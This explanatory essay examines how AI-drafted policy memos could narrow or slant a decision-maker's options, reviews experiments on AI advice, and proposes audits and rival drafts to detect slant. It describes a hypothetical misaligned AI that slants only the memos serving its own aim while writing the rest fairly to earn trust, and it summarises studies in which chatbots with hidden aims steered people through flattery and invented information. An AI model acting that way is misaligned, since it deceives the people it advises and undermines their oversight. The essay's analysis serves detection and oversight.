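In the table, a removed option's share goes to the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares. Splitting the walls option is assumed to add 10 points to the total for all walls, and the last two changes are assumed to add 10 points each for the four-town walls. Even if layout and wording had no effect on the minister, the first two changes would raise the walls from 20% to 50%. She would then probably choose a programme that protects fewer homes than the one she would have chosen from the fair memo.

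An engineer who checked the final memo would find every figure correct. Each change also has an innocent explanation, since ministers like short memos, funding periods matter, and walls can be built to different heights. From this memo alone, the minister can't tell whether the AI is slanting her options or just editing them.

### An aim of its own

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. If such a system favoured walls, it would probably be for a side effect, for example because the walls come with gates and sensors that an AI would run. Its best strategy would be to slant only the few memos that affect its aim and write the rest fairly, because a long record of good work would make people trust it.

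The evidence for this danger is indirect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two safety studies suggesting that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may strategically break norms to advance their objectives. Neither study (Greenblatt and others, 2024; Lynch and others, 2025) was about option memos.

Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that developers train models to perform tasks, not to survive, so capable AI need not have a drive for power. He still counts deceptive systems among the real risks. His argument is a reason to think a hidden aim is less likely, but a minister can't tell from a memo whether the AI that wrote it has one.

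### Somebody's instructions

The operator of an AI is the company or department that sets it up and writes its standing instructions. After a quarrel with farmers, a department might tell its AI never to propose storing floodwater on farmland, and the AI would then leave that option out of every flood memo. An AI supplier that also sells flood gates could give the same instruction for a worse reason, to sell more gates.

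Some instructions of this kind are legitimate. An elected government may rule options out, and in early 2025 a paper from the British think tank Institute for Government, *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, recommended that officials check that AI drafts fit the government's values. Such an instruction becomes a problem when the minister doesn't know what it excludes. A setting can also narrow her options without mentioning any policy. Singapore's government has a tool, Ideathon, that lets officials adjust how creative its answers are, and a cautious setting might well produce fewer unusual proposals.

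Standing instructions are at least written down, so an auditor with access can read them, which is not possible when a senior official gives guidance in a private conversation.

### Habits from training

An AI can also favour walls in its memos without anyone intending it. If it learned from texts that discuss walls far more often than flooded fields, it may suggest walls first. The Institute for Government warned that models tend to give "standard" answers and rarely suggest radical ones unless users push for them. A first draft may also rank some political principles above others without saying so, and an official who doesn't question that ranking may pass on assumptions the minister would reject.

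The research closest to the flood memo is about climate policy. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied how post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to give helpful answers, changes which climate solutions models mention. They put 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution to 29 models, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They report that models' answers converge in ways that affect which solutions appear, and that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range. But each model had to answer in one sentence, and a model that names one solution in a sentence might list ten in a memo. Narrowing can also improve the answers if the lost ones were poor.

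Researchers disagree about how narrow the range of models' answers is in general. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and described the answers as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues put a nearly identical question to 15 models and found one dominant answer with a long tail of others. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. They also objected that the earlier study had no human answers for comparison.

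*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people, on maths problems and essay feedback. The models' work scored 51% higher than people's on a measure of similarity in meaning, and it covered a narrower range of teaching methods. This is good evidence of narrowing in teaching, though flood policy may differ. For the minister, whether the model suggests storage rarely or never matters as much as the amount of narrowing, because another draft may turn up a rare suggestion but not one the model never makes.

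The market could also slant the memos. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler points out that people keep using systems whose results appeal to them, which rewards systems for influencing the world even if the systems have no intentions. If departments renew contracts for the AI whose memos ministers approve fastest, they may end up with one that makes most choices look easy.

### How an AI differs from human staff

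When people write an option memo, several of them usually work on it. An engineer lists schemes, an economist works out the costs and a third official shortens the list. Any of them may ask why an option such as storage was dropped, as one official questioned the Vietnam drafts in 1964. If one AI does all of this and writes the memo, nobody with a different view sees the longer list, and there is no colleague who lost an argument over it and might complain to the minister or a journalist.

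If the minister asks another ministry for a rival memo, its officials may use the same AI and miss the same scheme. Peter and colleagues warn that when a few models supply knowledge to everyone, a few institutions, often private companies, gain power over what people know about.

If the AI also has a record of the minister's past decisions, it could use it to work out which alternatives to the walls to leave out. Even an AI with no aim of its own could narrow her choices by using such a record. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, for each of 1,000 users. Its choices covered a narrower range of topics with a profile of the user than without one. Similarly, an AI that knows the minister has refused three times to flood farmland may stop suggesting it, even for a valley whose farmers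 would welcome the money.

Using AI may also leave fewer officials able to notice when a memo omits an option. Junior officials learn a subject partly by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, and the Institute for Government fears that they will learn less if an AI does this for them. For example, an official who has never compared flood schemes is unlikely to ask about water storage if the memo leaves it out.

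In other ways, an AI may be a weaker manipulator than an experienced official. It may know little about a ministry's unspoken alliances, because people rarely write them down. It can also reduce officials' power as gatekeepers, because a minister who can ask an AI about floods directly depends less on what her officials choose to send her.

### Fifty decisions in a thousand

Suppose an AI drafts memos for 1,000 decisions, and ministers reading a fair memo would have a 50% chance of choosing the AI's favoured option each time. If slanted memos raise that chance to 55%, ministers choose the favoured option about 550 times instead of 500, so the slant changes about 50 decisions. No single memo looks odd, because the favoured option would often have won anyway.

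The individual offices may not notice either. If ten offices make 100 decisions each, each office picks the favoured option about 55 times instead of 50. Even with fair memos, that count would typically vary by about 5 through chance alone, since the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. For all 1,000 decisions together, the standard deviation is only about 16, so an extra 50 would stand out to someone who pooled the records and knew that fair memos would have produced about 500.

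A human official who prepares 20 decisions a year with the same slant changes about one of them. Officials also favour different options, so their slants partly cancel out, whereas one AI might favour construction in every valley. But the 5 points are only an assumption, and slant will usually matter less when one option is clearly best.

### More options and more drafts

An AI's speed at drafting options can also help the minister. It can quickly list thirty flood schemes, including options outside the terms of the question. Choi and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with two options and asked for a compromise and for an alternative that changed the terms of the problem. In direct comparisons, GPT-5's alternatives that changed the terms won 68% of the time on average, and those written by people with graduate training won 24%. On feasibility alone, the figures were 44% and 43%. The models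 seem good at producing attractive alternatives when asked, but less good at making sure they would work. An AI asked only to choose between walls and doors might compare the two without suggesting anything else.

A minister can also ask for the memo again. If one draft in five includes storage, ten independent drafts have an 89% chance of including it at least once. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model add less and less variety. In one test, models named notable people in various professions, and the answers covered only 2% to 24% of the names on the reference lists. The study also found that different models tend to give different answers, which suggests that switching models may help more than rerunning one. More drafts won't help if a standing instruction from the operator keeps an option out of the memo.

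Asking an AI for varied options may help less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse by a computer's measure of their meaning. Tan and colleagues examined what the maths problems and feedback required of students, and found that such prompts mostly changed surface features. Similarly, an AI asked for varied options in a flood memo could list ten that are all types of wall.

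Thirty schemes are also too many for the minister to read about, so someone has to shorten the list. The Institute for Government expects officials to do this when AI generates the options. An official who cuts thirty schemes to three has much the same power as one who wrote the three himself.

### Tools already in use

Official accounts show that armed forces are already testing AI tools that generate options. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A general said that some of the AI's plans would not work and that the errors were subtle (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). After a later experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the plans people made (Henley, *Human-machine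 teaming in battle management*). These are the Air Force's own figures, and they don't measure whether a better plan was missing from the list. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a July 2026 trial of COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. Britain's Department for Business and Trade has a more modest tool that checks the quality of submissions to ministers. Dennen and Chernbumroong stress that an official who uses AI text in a submission still has their name on it (*From Redbox to DBT Assist*, 2026).

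### When AIs propose and people choose

Drexler wants to avoid relying on one powerful AI by dividing the work, as large human projects do. In his "open agency" model, several AI systems propose plans and others criticise and compare them. People choose a plan, and other systems carry it out in limited steps under a budget. He argues that this makes mistakes tolerable, because people discard most proposals and can revise a plan as results come in.

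For the flood budget, three models might each draft a list of options, and a fourth might check the lists for errors before the minister chooses. This would be safer than a memo from one AI because a misaligned model would have to get its slant past competitors and critics. Drexler thinks AI systems arranged this way are unlikely to collude because their roles set them against each other.

But the minister gets a wider option set only if the proposers differ. Drexler notes that one large model could in principle fill every role. The proposer and the critic might then both overlook storage without colluding, because they have the same gaps. Drexler favours diverse training, which would help. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, points out that he says little about the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can build.

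AI critics may also share the proposers' preferences. Choi and colleagues added two alternatives to each dilemma and had 15 models choose among all four options. On average, the models picked one of the added alternatives 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41% when people had. Human participants did so 62% and 60% of the time. The AI-written and human-written alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so the models' gap may not reflect a preference for AI-written options, but it is a reason to include human critics.

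Whoever writes the prompt can also limit the options a model proposes. If an official asks every system "Which flood defences should we pay for?", he has excluded buying out homes at risk before any of them proposes a plan.

Revising a plan as results come in corrects only the faults that show up in the results. Engineers will tell the minister if the walls leak, and she can pay for repairs. But she may never learn that storage would have protected another 1,000 homes if the walls hold.

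## What have experiments with AI advice found?

People choose an option more often when an AI points it out, even if it is a poor one. In one experiment, chatbots with a hidden aim steered many people towards bad choices, yet most users found them helpful. But AI advice often improves decisions, and sometimes it has no clear effect. Most of these experiments showed people every option, so they are better evidence about the effects of highlighting or arguing for an option than about the effects of leaving one out.

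### Treatments on a list

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases based on real patients who were hard to treat. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments. An AI system trained on hospital records advised them on every case but one.

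The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three types of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three "options to consider", or up to three "options to avoid". The advice highlighted some treatments but left all of them available. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could count how often physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments.

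Physicians who saw an AI-generated list of options to consider picked a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, while physicians deciding without AI picked the same treatments 15.6% of the time. The researchers also classified lists as good or poor by whether following them would have raised or lowered the rate of best choices.

| Options to consider | Picked without AI | Picked when the AI listed them |
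|---|---|---|
| All lists | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Good lists | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Poor lists | 1.8% | 17.8% |

Without the AI, physicians almost never chose the treatments on the poor lists, but they chose them more than a sixth of the time when the AI listed them. Physicians chose listed treatments more often by 27.5 percentage points when the lists were good and by 16 points when they were poor, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

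Even so, decision quality hardly changed. Physicians given options to consider picked a best treatment 47.9% of the time, against 47.1% without AI, perhaps because the good lists helped about as much as the poor ones hurt. The lists changed many choices, but someone who checked only average decision quality would have concluded that they had no effect.

The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the comparison of good and poor lists uses only three cases of each. The physicians spent less than two minutes on a typical case and were not seeing real patients.

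### A single recommendation

Physicians who received a single AI recommendation picked a best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have led them to one only 31.8% of the time, so they were not simply deferring to it. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid (42.9%). Their lead over physicians who saw options to consider or had no AI could be due to chance.

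These physicians also followed poor advice. The share choosing the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, with no significant difference between good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, many physicians adapted it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different plan for vasopressors. The share choosing a neighbouring treatment rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, though that rise alone could be chance. It fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. Under poor advice, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further away.

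After physicians saw the single recommendation, the share who chose to give one patient some fluid first, and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed, rose by 24 points. The AI could not have suggested this, because its model contained no treatments that depended on how the patient responded. Physicians could choose it because it was still on the full list. A minister who sees only the options an AI has drafted has no such list to choose from.

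A few physicians explained why the shorter advice worked better for them. Some said that disagreeing with a recommendation made them look at the patient again, while one who saw several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A list of options from an AI may therefore prompt less independent thought than an open recommendation the reader can argue with. That would be a problem for anyone who asks an AI for options to avoid its influence, but the evidence comes from one study, and the difference in quality between the two formats was not significant.

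### Changing how many options there are

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, varied the option set itself, though without AI. They presented 402 American physicians with two invented patients. One had back pain and wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. A computer alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Some physicians saw one such drug and others saw two, three or four. The researchers drew the drugs at random from a list of similar ones, so that a favourite brand could not explain the results.

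| Alternatives to the opioid | Physicians who chose an alternative |
|---|---|
| One | 30.5% |
| Two | 55.2% |
| Three | 58.8% |
| Four | 55.2% |

If physicians had picked at random, these shares would have been 50%, 67%, 75% and 80%. Instead, a second alternative made a large difference and further ones added little or nothing. In the other case, about a hip surgery referral, a second alternative raised the share from 57.5% to 67.8%. Splitting the walls in the flood memo might work the same way.

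There are two reasons for caution. A well-known earlier study by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir found the opposite, that a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep their existing plan. In the newer trial, 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the rest. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

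### An option the AI thought of

An AI can also add an option that the decision-maker hadn't considered. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name two options in a real decision they faced, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. A control group imagined the future by themselves. Others talked to avatars with the participant's face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of the participant's voice. Each avatar spoke as if it had lived with one of the options.

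One group also met an avatar for a third option, which the AI had generated from the participant's goals and values. In the doctor and engineer example, the third option was professor of bioengineering. This group chose a new option more often than the control group did. Participants who met an avatar for only one of their own two options tended to move towards that option. They were unlikely to have forgotten the other, since they had named both minutes earlier.

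These results suggest that an AI can widen the range of options people consider as well as narrow it. But talking with a likeness of oneself is much more vivid than reading a line in a memo, and the study can't show how many people would have taken up the third option if they had only read about it. The researchers also asked participants right after the conversation what they would do, and did not record what they actually did.

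### Chatbots with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of deliberate steering. Its 233 participants considered three invented problems about either purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

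All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. A second had the hidden aim of steering the user to a harmful option. It would earn 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had the participant's personality test scores.

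| Problem and result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
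| Emotional: found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another. The purchase figures come from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The gap between the two chatbots is large in both places, at 33 points in the results section and 26.5 in the abstract.

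The tactics made little difference, so someone who wants an AI to steer people may only need to give it the aim. In the purchase problems, 13.2% of participants whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had tactics. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

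All participants saw the same four options in random order, and the chatbots could not remove any of them. The chatbots tried to influence participants through conversation, choosing what to emphasise but also arguing, flattering and sometimes lying. In the purchase problems, the chatbot with tactics diverted attention in 23.1% of its responses and made up information in 3.9%. The results therefore can't show how much a chatbot could influence people using only true statements and careful selection. Participants also gave opinions about someone else's invented problem, with no money at stake and no brands they already knew, which probably made them easier to sway.

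### Wording in medical advice

An AI can also mislead people without such instructions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the American medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training. Participants answered alone, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answer.

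Over 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong. This rate was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at zero, and highest for a small open model, at 6.6%. Gemini's analyses led people to correct 20.0% of answers, and the small model's led them to correct 15.1%.

Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the harmful changes to wording. One participant correctly answered a question about a patient who had earwax but reported hearing well, then switched answers because the AI wrote that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". The researchers see this as loss aversion, since the AI drew attention to something that might go wrong. But the AI also made a new claim about the patient, so the participant may have responded to the claim itself as much as to its wording.

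The overall figures don't separate the two either. People who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the AI's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The 5.6% is better evidence for an effect of wording, because these people abandoned an answer the AI agreed with. However, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.4% of the time even when the AI was wrong. Some people evidently improve or spoil their answers just by thinking again, and the study had no group that did so without AI. Cheng and colleagues tested different wordings of the same information, but the decision-makers in that test were AI models.

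### Suggestions while someone writes

An official who writes his own memo may still use an AI that completes his sentences. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI suggested how to continue. The researchers told the AI to favour one side so that its influence would be easier to see. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions and analysed records of 1,291 sessions.

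Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on it if they agreed. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the AI had suggested something on it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything.

Bhat and colleagues call this a form of agenda setting, which fits because the AI influenced what people wrote about as well as which side they took. The statistical link may overstate the effect, because the AI based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. A writer who was about to mention teenagers' mental health was therefore also more likely to receive a suggestion about it. Still, the interviews make some real influence plausible. If the same thing happens with option memos, an official could draft a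 memo around the first two schemes an AI suggests and believe that he chose them himself.

### Advice that left donations alone

People can rate an AI advisor highly without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisors, and the researchers carried out the winner's decision with real money.

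Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, although participants thought the AI was more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. The evidence for no effect is only weak to moderate. Given the figures, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

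The AI had no hidden aim and mostly agreed with whoever it was talking to. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. An AI's answers to a direct question may therefore be a poor guide to what it will tell a minister whose views it can see.

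### Flattery that brought choices closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an AI that agrees with people pushes them further in the direction they already lean. The study had 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or to nobody, and then decided.

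The chatbot flattered people by raising 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposing initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. A more flattering version narrowed the gap less, but still did not push the groups further apart than they were without a chatbot.

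Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, which supports their view. The result is less reassuring about steering, because a chatbot that nudged everyone towards giving $5 would also narrow the gap between the two groups. Where there is no correct answer, more similar choices could mean that people considered more arguments or that they all heard the same ones.

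### What the experiments leave open

The experiments differ in what people could choose from and in what depended on the choice.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Options open to participants | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Which treatments the AI highlighted | The same full list for everyone | Written cases |
| Altinger and colleagues | Number of alternatives, without AI | Two to five | Written cases |
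| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Which futures an avatar presented | Participants' own two, sometimes with a third | Real decisions, but only stated intentions |
| Sabour and colleagues | The chatbot's aim | The same four for everyone | Invented problems |
| Cheng and colleagues | Which model wrote the analysis | The same exam answers for everyone | Exam questions |
| Maier and colleagues | Source of advice | Any split of £97 | Real lottery |
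| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chatbot, and how much it flattered | The same for everyone | Real incentives |

Altinger and colleagues were the only ones to change just the option set, and they did not use AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues let an AI add an option but also gave it a face and a voice. None of these experiments hid an option that participants would have wanted, though hiding one is the simplest thing an AI could do in a memo.

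None of the experiments tested ministers or other political leaders either. The physicians are the nearest equivalent, because they were experts choosing in their own field, but they had no advisers, opponents or voters to answer to. No experiment followed people who relied on the same AI for months, so there are only hints about what repeated advice might do. In the emotional problems, participants seemed to become slightly easier to steer from one problem to the next, though this could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot narrowed the gap in choices more among people who already used AI at least weekly.

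Researchers can separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of the argument for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book that they would receive. Two chatbots used the same layout, with sponsored books first, but one described those books neutrally while the other tried to persuade people to choose them. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of persuasion.

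A similar experiment could test the effect of leaving out an option. Researchers could give officials the flood problem with either a full memo or one that omits storage. Both memos would contain accurate figures and no recommendation. Fewer officials will choose storage if it isn't listed, so the researchers would count how many write it in anyway. If 50% choose storage from the full memo and 5% of the others write it in, the omission has changed the choice of about 45% of those given the shorter memo. The researchers could then repeat the test with a warning that an AI chose the options, to find out whether suspicion helps people name what is missing.

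## How can a slanted set of options be found out and corrected?

A decision-maker can find some kinds of slant by questioning a single memo, and can get around others by asking separate people to prepare rival options. A slight slant across many memos shows up only in the records of hundreds of decisions.

### Questions for one memo

Before she opens the memo, the minister can write down what she wants from the junction and every way she can think of to get it. She can then compare her list with her official's. In the studies by Bond and colleagues, people missed about half of the objectives they later called relevant, so she should use headings such as cost, safety and road users, and assume that her first list is too short. This might take half an hour, and it can only turn up options she already knows.

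Next she can ask which options the official dropped, and why. The argument for asking is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Once the official gives a reason for dropping an option, she has something to check. If the drafter of the flood memo replies that upstream storage takes longer than the funding period, the finance ministry can tell her that it has extended the period twice. She could also let anyone who worked on the memo attach one option that the drafter cut, much as a discharge petition lets members of Congress force a vote on a blocked bill. The drawbacks are that the memo gets longer and that officials who expect the question may fill their answers with options nobody would want.

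Restating each outcome as both a gain and a loss takes one line per option, and in Druckman's experiment seeing both wordings often removed the framing effect. The minister needs the total to do this herself. She can restate "protects 5,000 homes" as "leaves 5,000 unprotected" only if she knows that 10,000 are at risk.

To test the grouping, she can have someone arrange the same options under different headings, then divide her budget again herself at a second sitting. If her figures change, the headings influenced at least one of the two divisions.

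She can also cross out the extremes and ask whether the middle option still appeals to her next to slightly cheaper and slightly more expensive versions. In the camera experiment, adding a third option raised the middle one's share by only seven points, so she shouldn't expect a dramatic change. She can't forget the extremes once she has seen them, so it is better to show the shorter list to a colleague who hasn't read the memo.

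Finally, she should ask someone outside the official's office what will happen if she signs nothing. This check may take only a phone call, and it is probably the most useful for the effort, because a false default, like the school closures that Oregon's voters feared too much, makes every option on the list look better. It fails if the memo arrives too late for her to call anyone.

A memo written in good faith can fail any of these tests. The minister can use them to learn whether her choice depends on how the official prepared the memo, but not whether he meant to steer her.

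### Three teams for Eisenhower

An official who writes up every option can plan his favourite in detail and only sketch the rest. When President Dwight Eisenhower had to choose a strategy in 1953, he avoided this by giving each option its own team (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025, *Project Solarium*). He had inherited an expensive military build-up against the Soviet Union, and his advisers disagreed about what to do next.

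Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, set out three approaches:

- Team A argued for containment, President Truman's policy of limiting Soviet expansion without direct confrontation.
- Team B argued for drawing a line and using force if the Soviet Union crossed it.
- Team C argued for rollback, which meant actively reducing Soviet influence, for instance in Eastern Europe.

A separate panel of experts wrote the teams' terms of reference, which were meant to make each team work out the forces, money, timetable and acts of Congress its approach would require, and the casualties and allied reactions it would cause. Each team had seven members, who argued for their approach as a lawyer would in court. George Kennan, who led the containment team, had supported that policy for years. All the teams started from the same documents and briefings.

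The teams presented to the president on a single day in July, after about six weeks. Eisenhower ruled out any policy that America's allies would not support, that cost too much or that raised the risk of general war. He kept containment as the basis of his strategy. The Council's staff then summarised the three cases for a further meeting, and the teams' representatives agreed to the summaries, according to the *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953). Getting their agreement was a useful precaution, because someone who summarises three cases can easily favour one. The National Security Council (1953) adopted the resulting policy on 29 October.

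Smith and colleagues admire the method and plan to try a modern version in Britain, but there is little evidence that it improved Eisenhower's decision. He ended up with a version of the policy he had inherited, and nobody knows what he would have chosen from an ordinary memo. Robert Bowie, a senior State Department official, recalled that Eisenhower wanted his advisers to hear him say "this is the way it's going to be," so the exercise may have been partly a way to end an argument.

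The teams were also less separate than the design suggests. Smith and colleagues say the teams worked independently until they first rehearsed their arguments, but a plan from May called for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas. And no team could propose a fourth approach, because Eisenhower and Dulles had already chosen the three. Separate teams are therefore better at strengthening the listed options than at finding missing ones.

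Governments have rarely repeated the exercise. Smith and colleagues mention a US cybersecurity commission set up by a 2019 defence law, and very limited use by the British foreign and defence ministries. They don't explain why, but the method's requirements suggest some reasons. Three teams of seven working for six weeks spent 126 person-weeks on one decision, not counting the panel and staff. The teams could speak freely because they worked in secret, and secrecy would be harder to arrange for a question about migration or health. The method also needs the right leader. James Andrew Lewis, an analyst at a Washington think tank, argued that the original did better than the cybersecurity commission partly because it served one expert president rather than the many members of Congress.

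A minister can use the same idea on a smaller scale by asking two officials to write up rival schemes under identical headings and letting each correct the summary of their own scheme.

### Comparing drafts and keeping records

An auditor with access to many memos has more ways to detect a slanted set of options than someone who reads only one. For example, the auditor can give the same request to two offices that don't see each other's work, then ask why any option appears in only one draft.

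The overlap between the drafts also gives a rough estimate of how many options both offices missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one office lists six options, the other lists five, and three are on both lists. The second office found half of the first office's options. If it also found half of all the options, its list of five means there are ten in total. The two lists contain eight different options, so neither office listed the other two. This estimate will be too low if the offices think alike, because their lists will overlap more.

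The other method is to keep a record of every memo, with the options it listed, their order, the default it stated and what the minister chose. Auditors should write down which option they think the drafter favoured in each memo before they count how often the minister chose it. Otherwise they may assume the drafter favoured whichever option was chosen.

Suppose the favoured option would win 50% of the time with fair memos, and a slant raises this to 55%. The auditors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an 80% chance of detecting the slant if it exists. Over n decisions with fair memos, the option's share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided 5% test raises an alarm if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To cross that line 80% of the time, the slanted memos' true share of 55% must be 0.84 of its own standard deviations beyond it. So:

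0.05 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n

This makes √n about 28 and n about 780. Larger slants need far fewer decisions.

| Favoured option's share with slanted memos | Decisions needed | Time for an office that makes 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 | Nearly 8 years |
| 60% | About 190 | Nearly 2 years |
| 70% | About 47 | 6 months |

Few ministers stay in one office for eight years. Ten offices that pooled their records would have enough decisions to detect a slant in about nine months, but this works only if their memos are slanted in the same direction, as they might be if one AI wrote them all.

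### Why the baseline is rarely known

The calculation assumes that the auditors know how often the option would win with fair memos (50%), but they can't observe this. If the option wins 55% of the time, it may simply be good. Records from earlier years don't resolve the uncertainty, because other officials wrote those memos about different problems and with their own slants.

The auditors could instead toss a coin to decide which of two drafters writes each memo, and compare the minister's choices. Both shares would then vary by chance, so the auditors would need about 1,560 decisions from each drafter, four times the total needed when only one share varies. Even if they found a difference, they could not tell from it which drafter was slanting the memos.

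The influence of the order in which options are listed can be tested. If a minister receives memos with three options each, and someone other than the drafter shuffles the options at random, the first one listed should be chosen about a third of the time over many memos, regardless of the options' merits. If it is chosen more often than that, the order is influencing the minister. Shuffling also takes control of the order away from the drafter, but it doesn't change which option is in the middle on cost.

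### A second AI as a checker

A second AI could question every memo within seconds, but the memo may sway the checker as well.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight language models play a game that people had played before. Players chose among baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was inside. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99%. When the game offered one basket as a default, people chose it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did. Two other models were about as sensitive to the default as people were. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. All eight models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

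Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested gain and loss wording in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. The advice could be yes, no or uncertain, and it changed with the wording in 32.4% of matched cases. It almost never flipped between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the question mentioned failure. A checker might therefore become more confident in rejecting an option only because the drafter stated its chance of failure instead of its chance of success.

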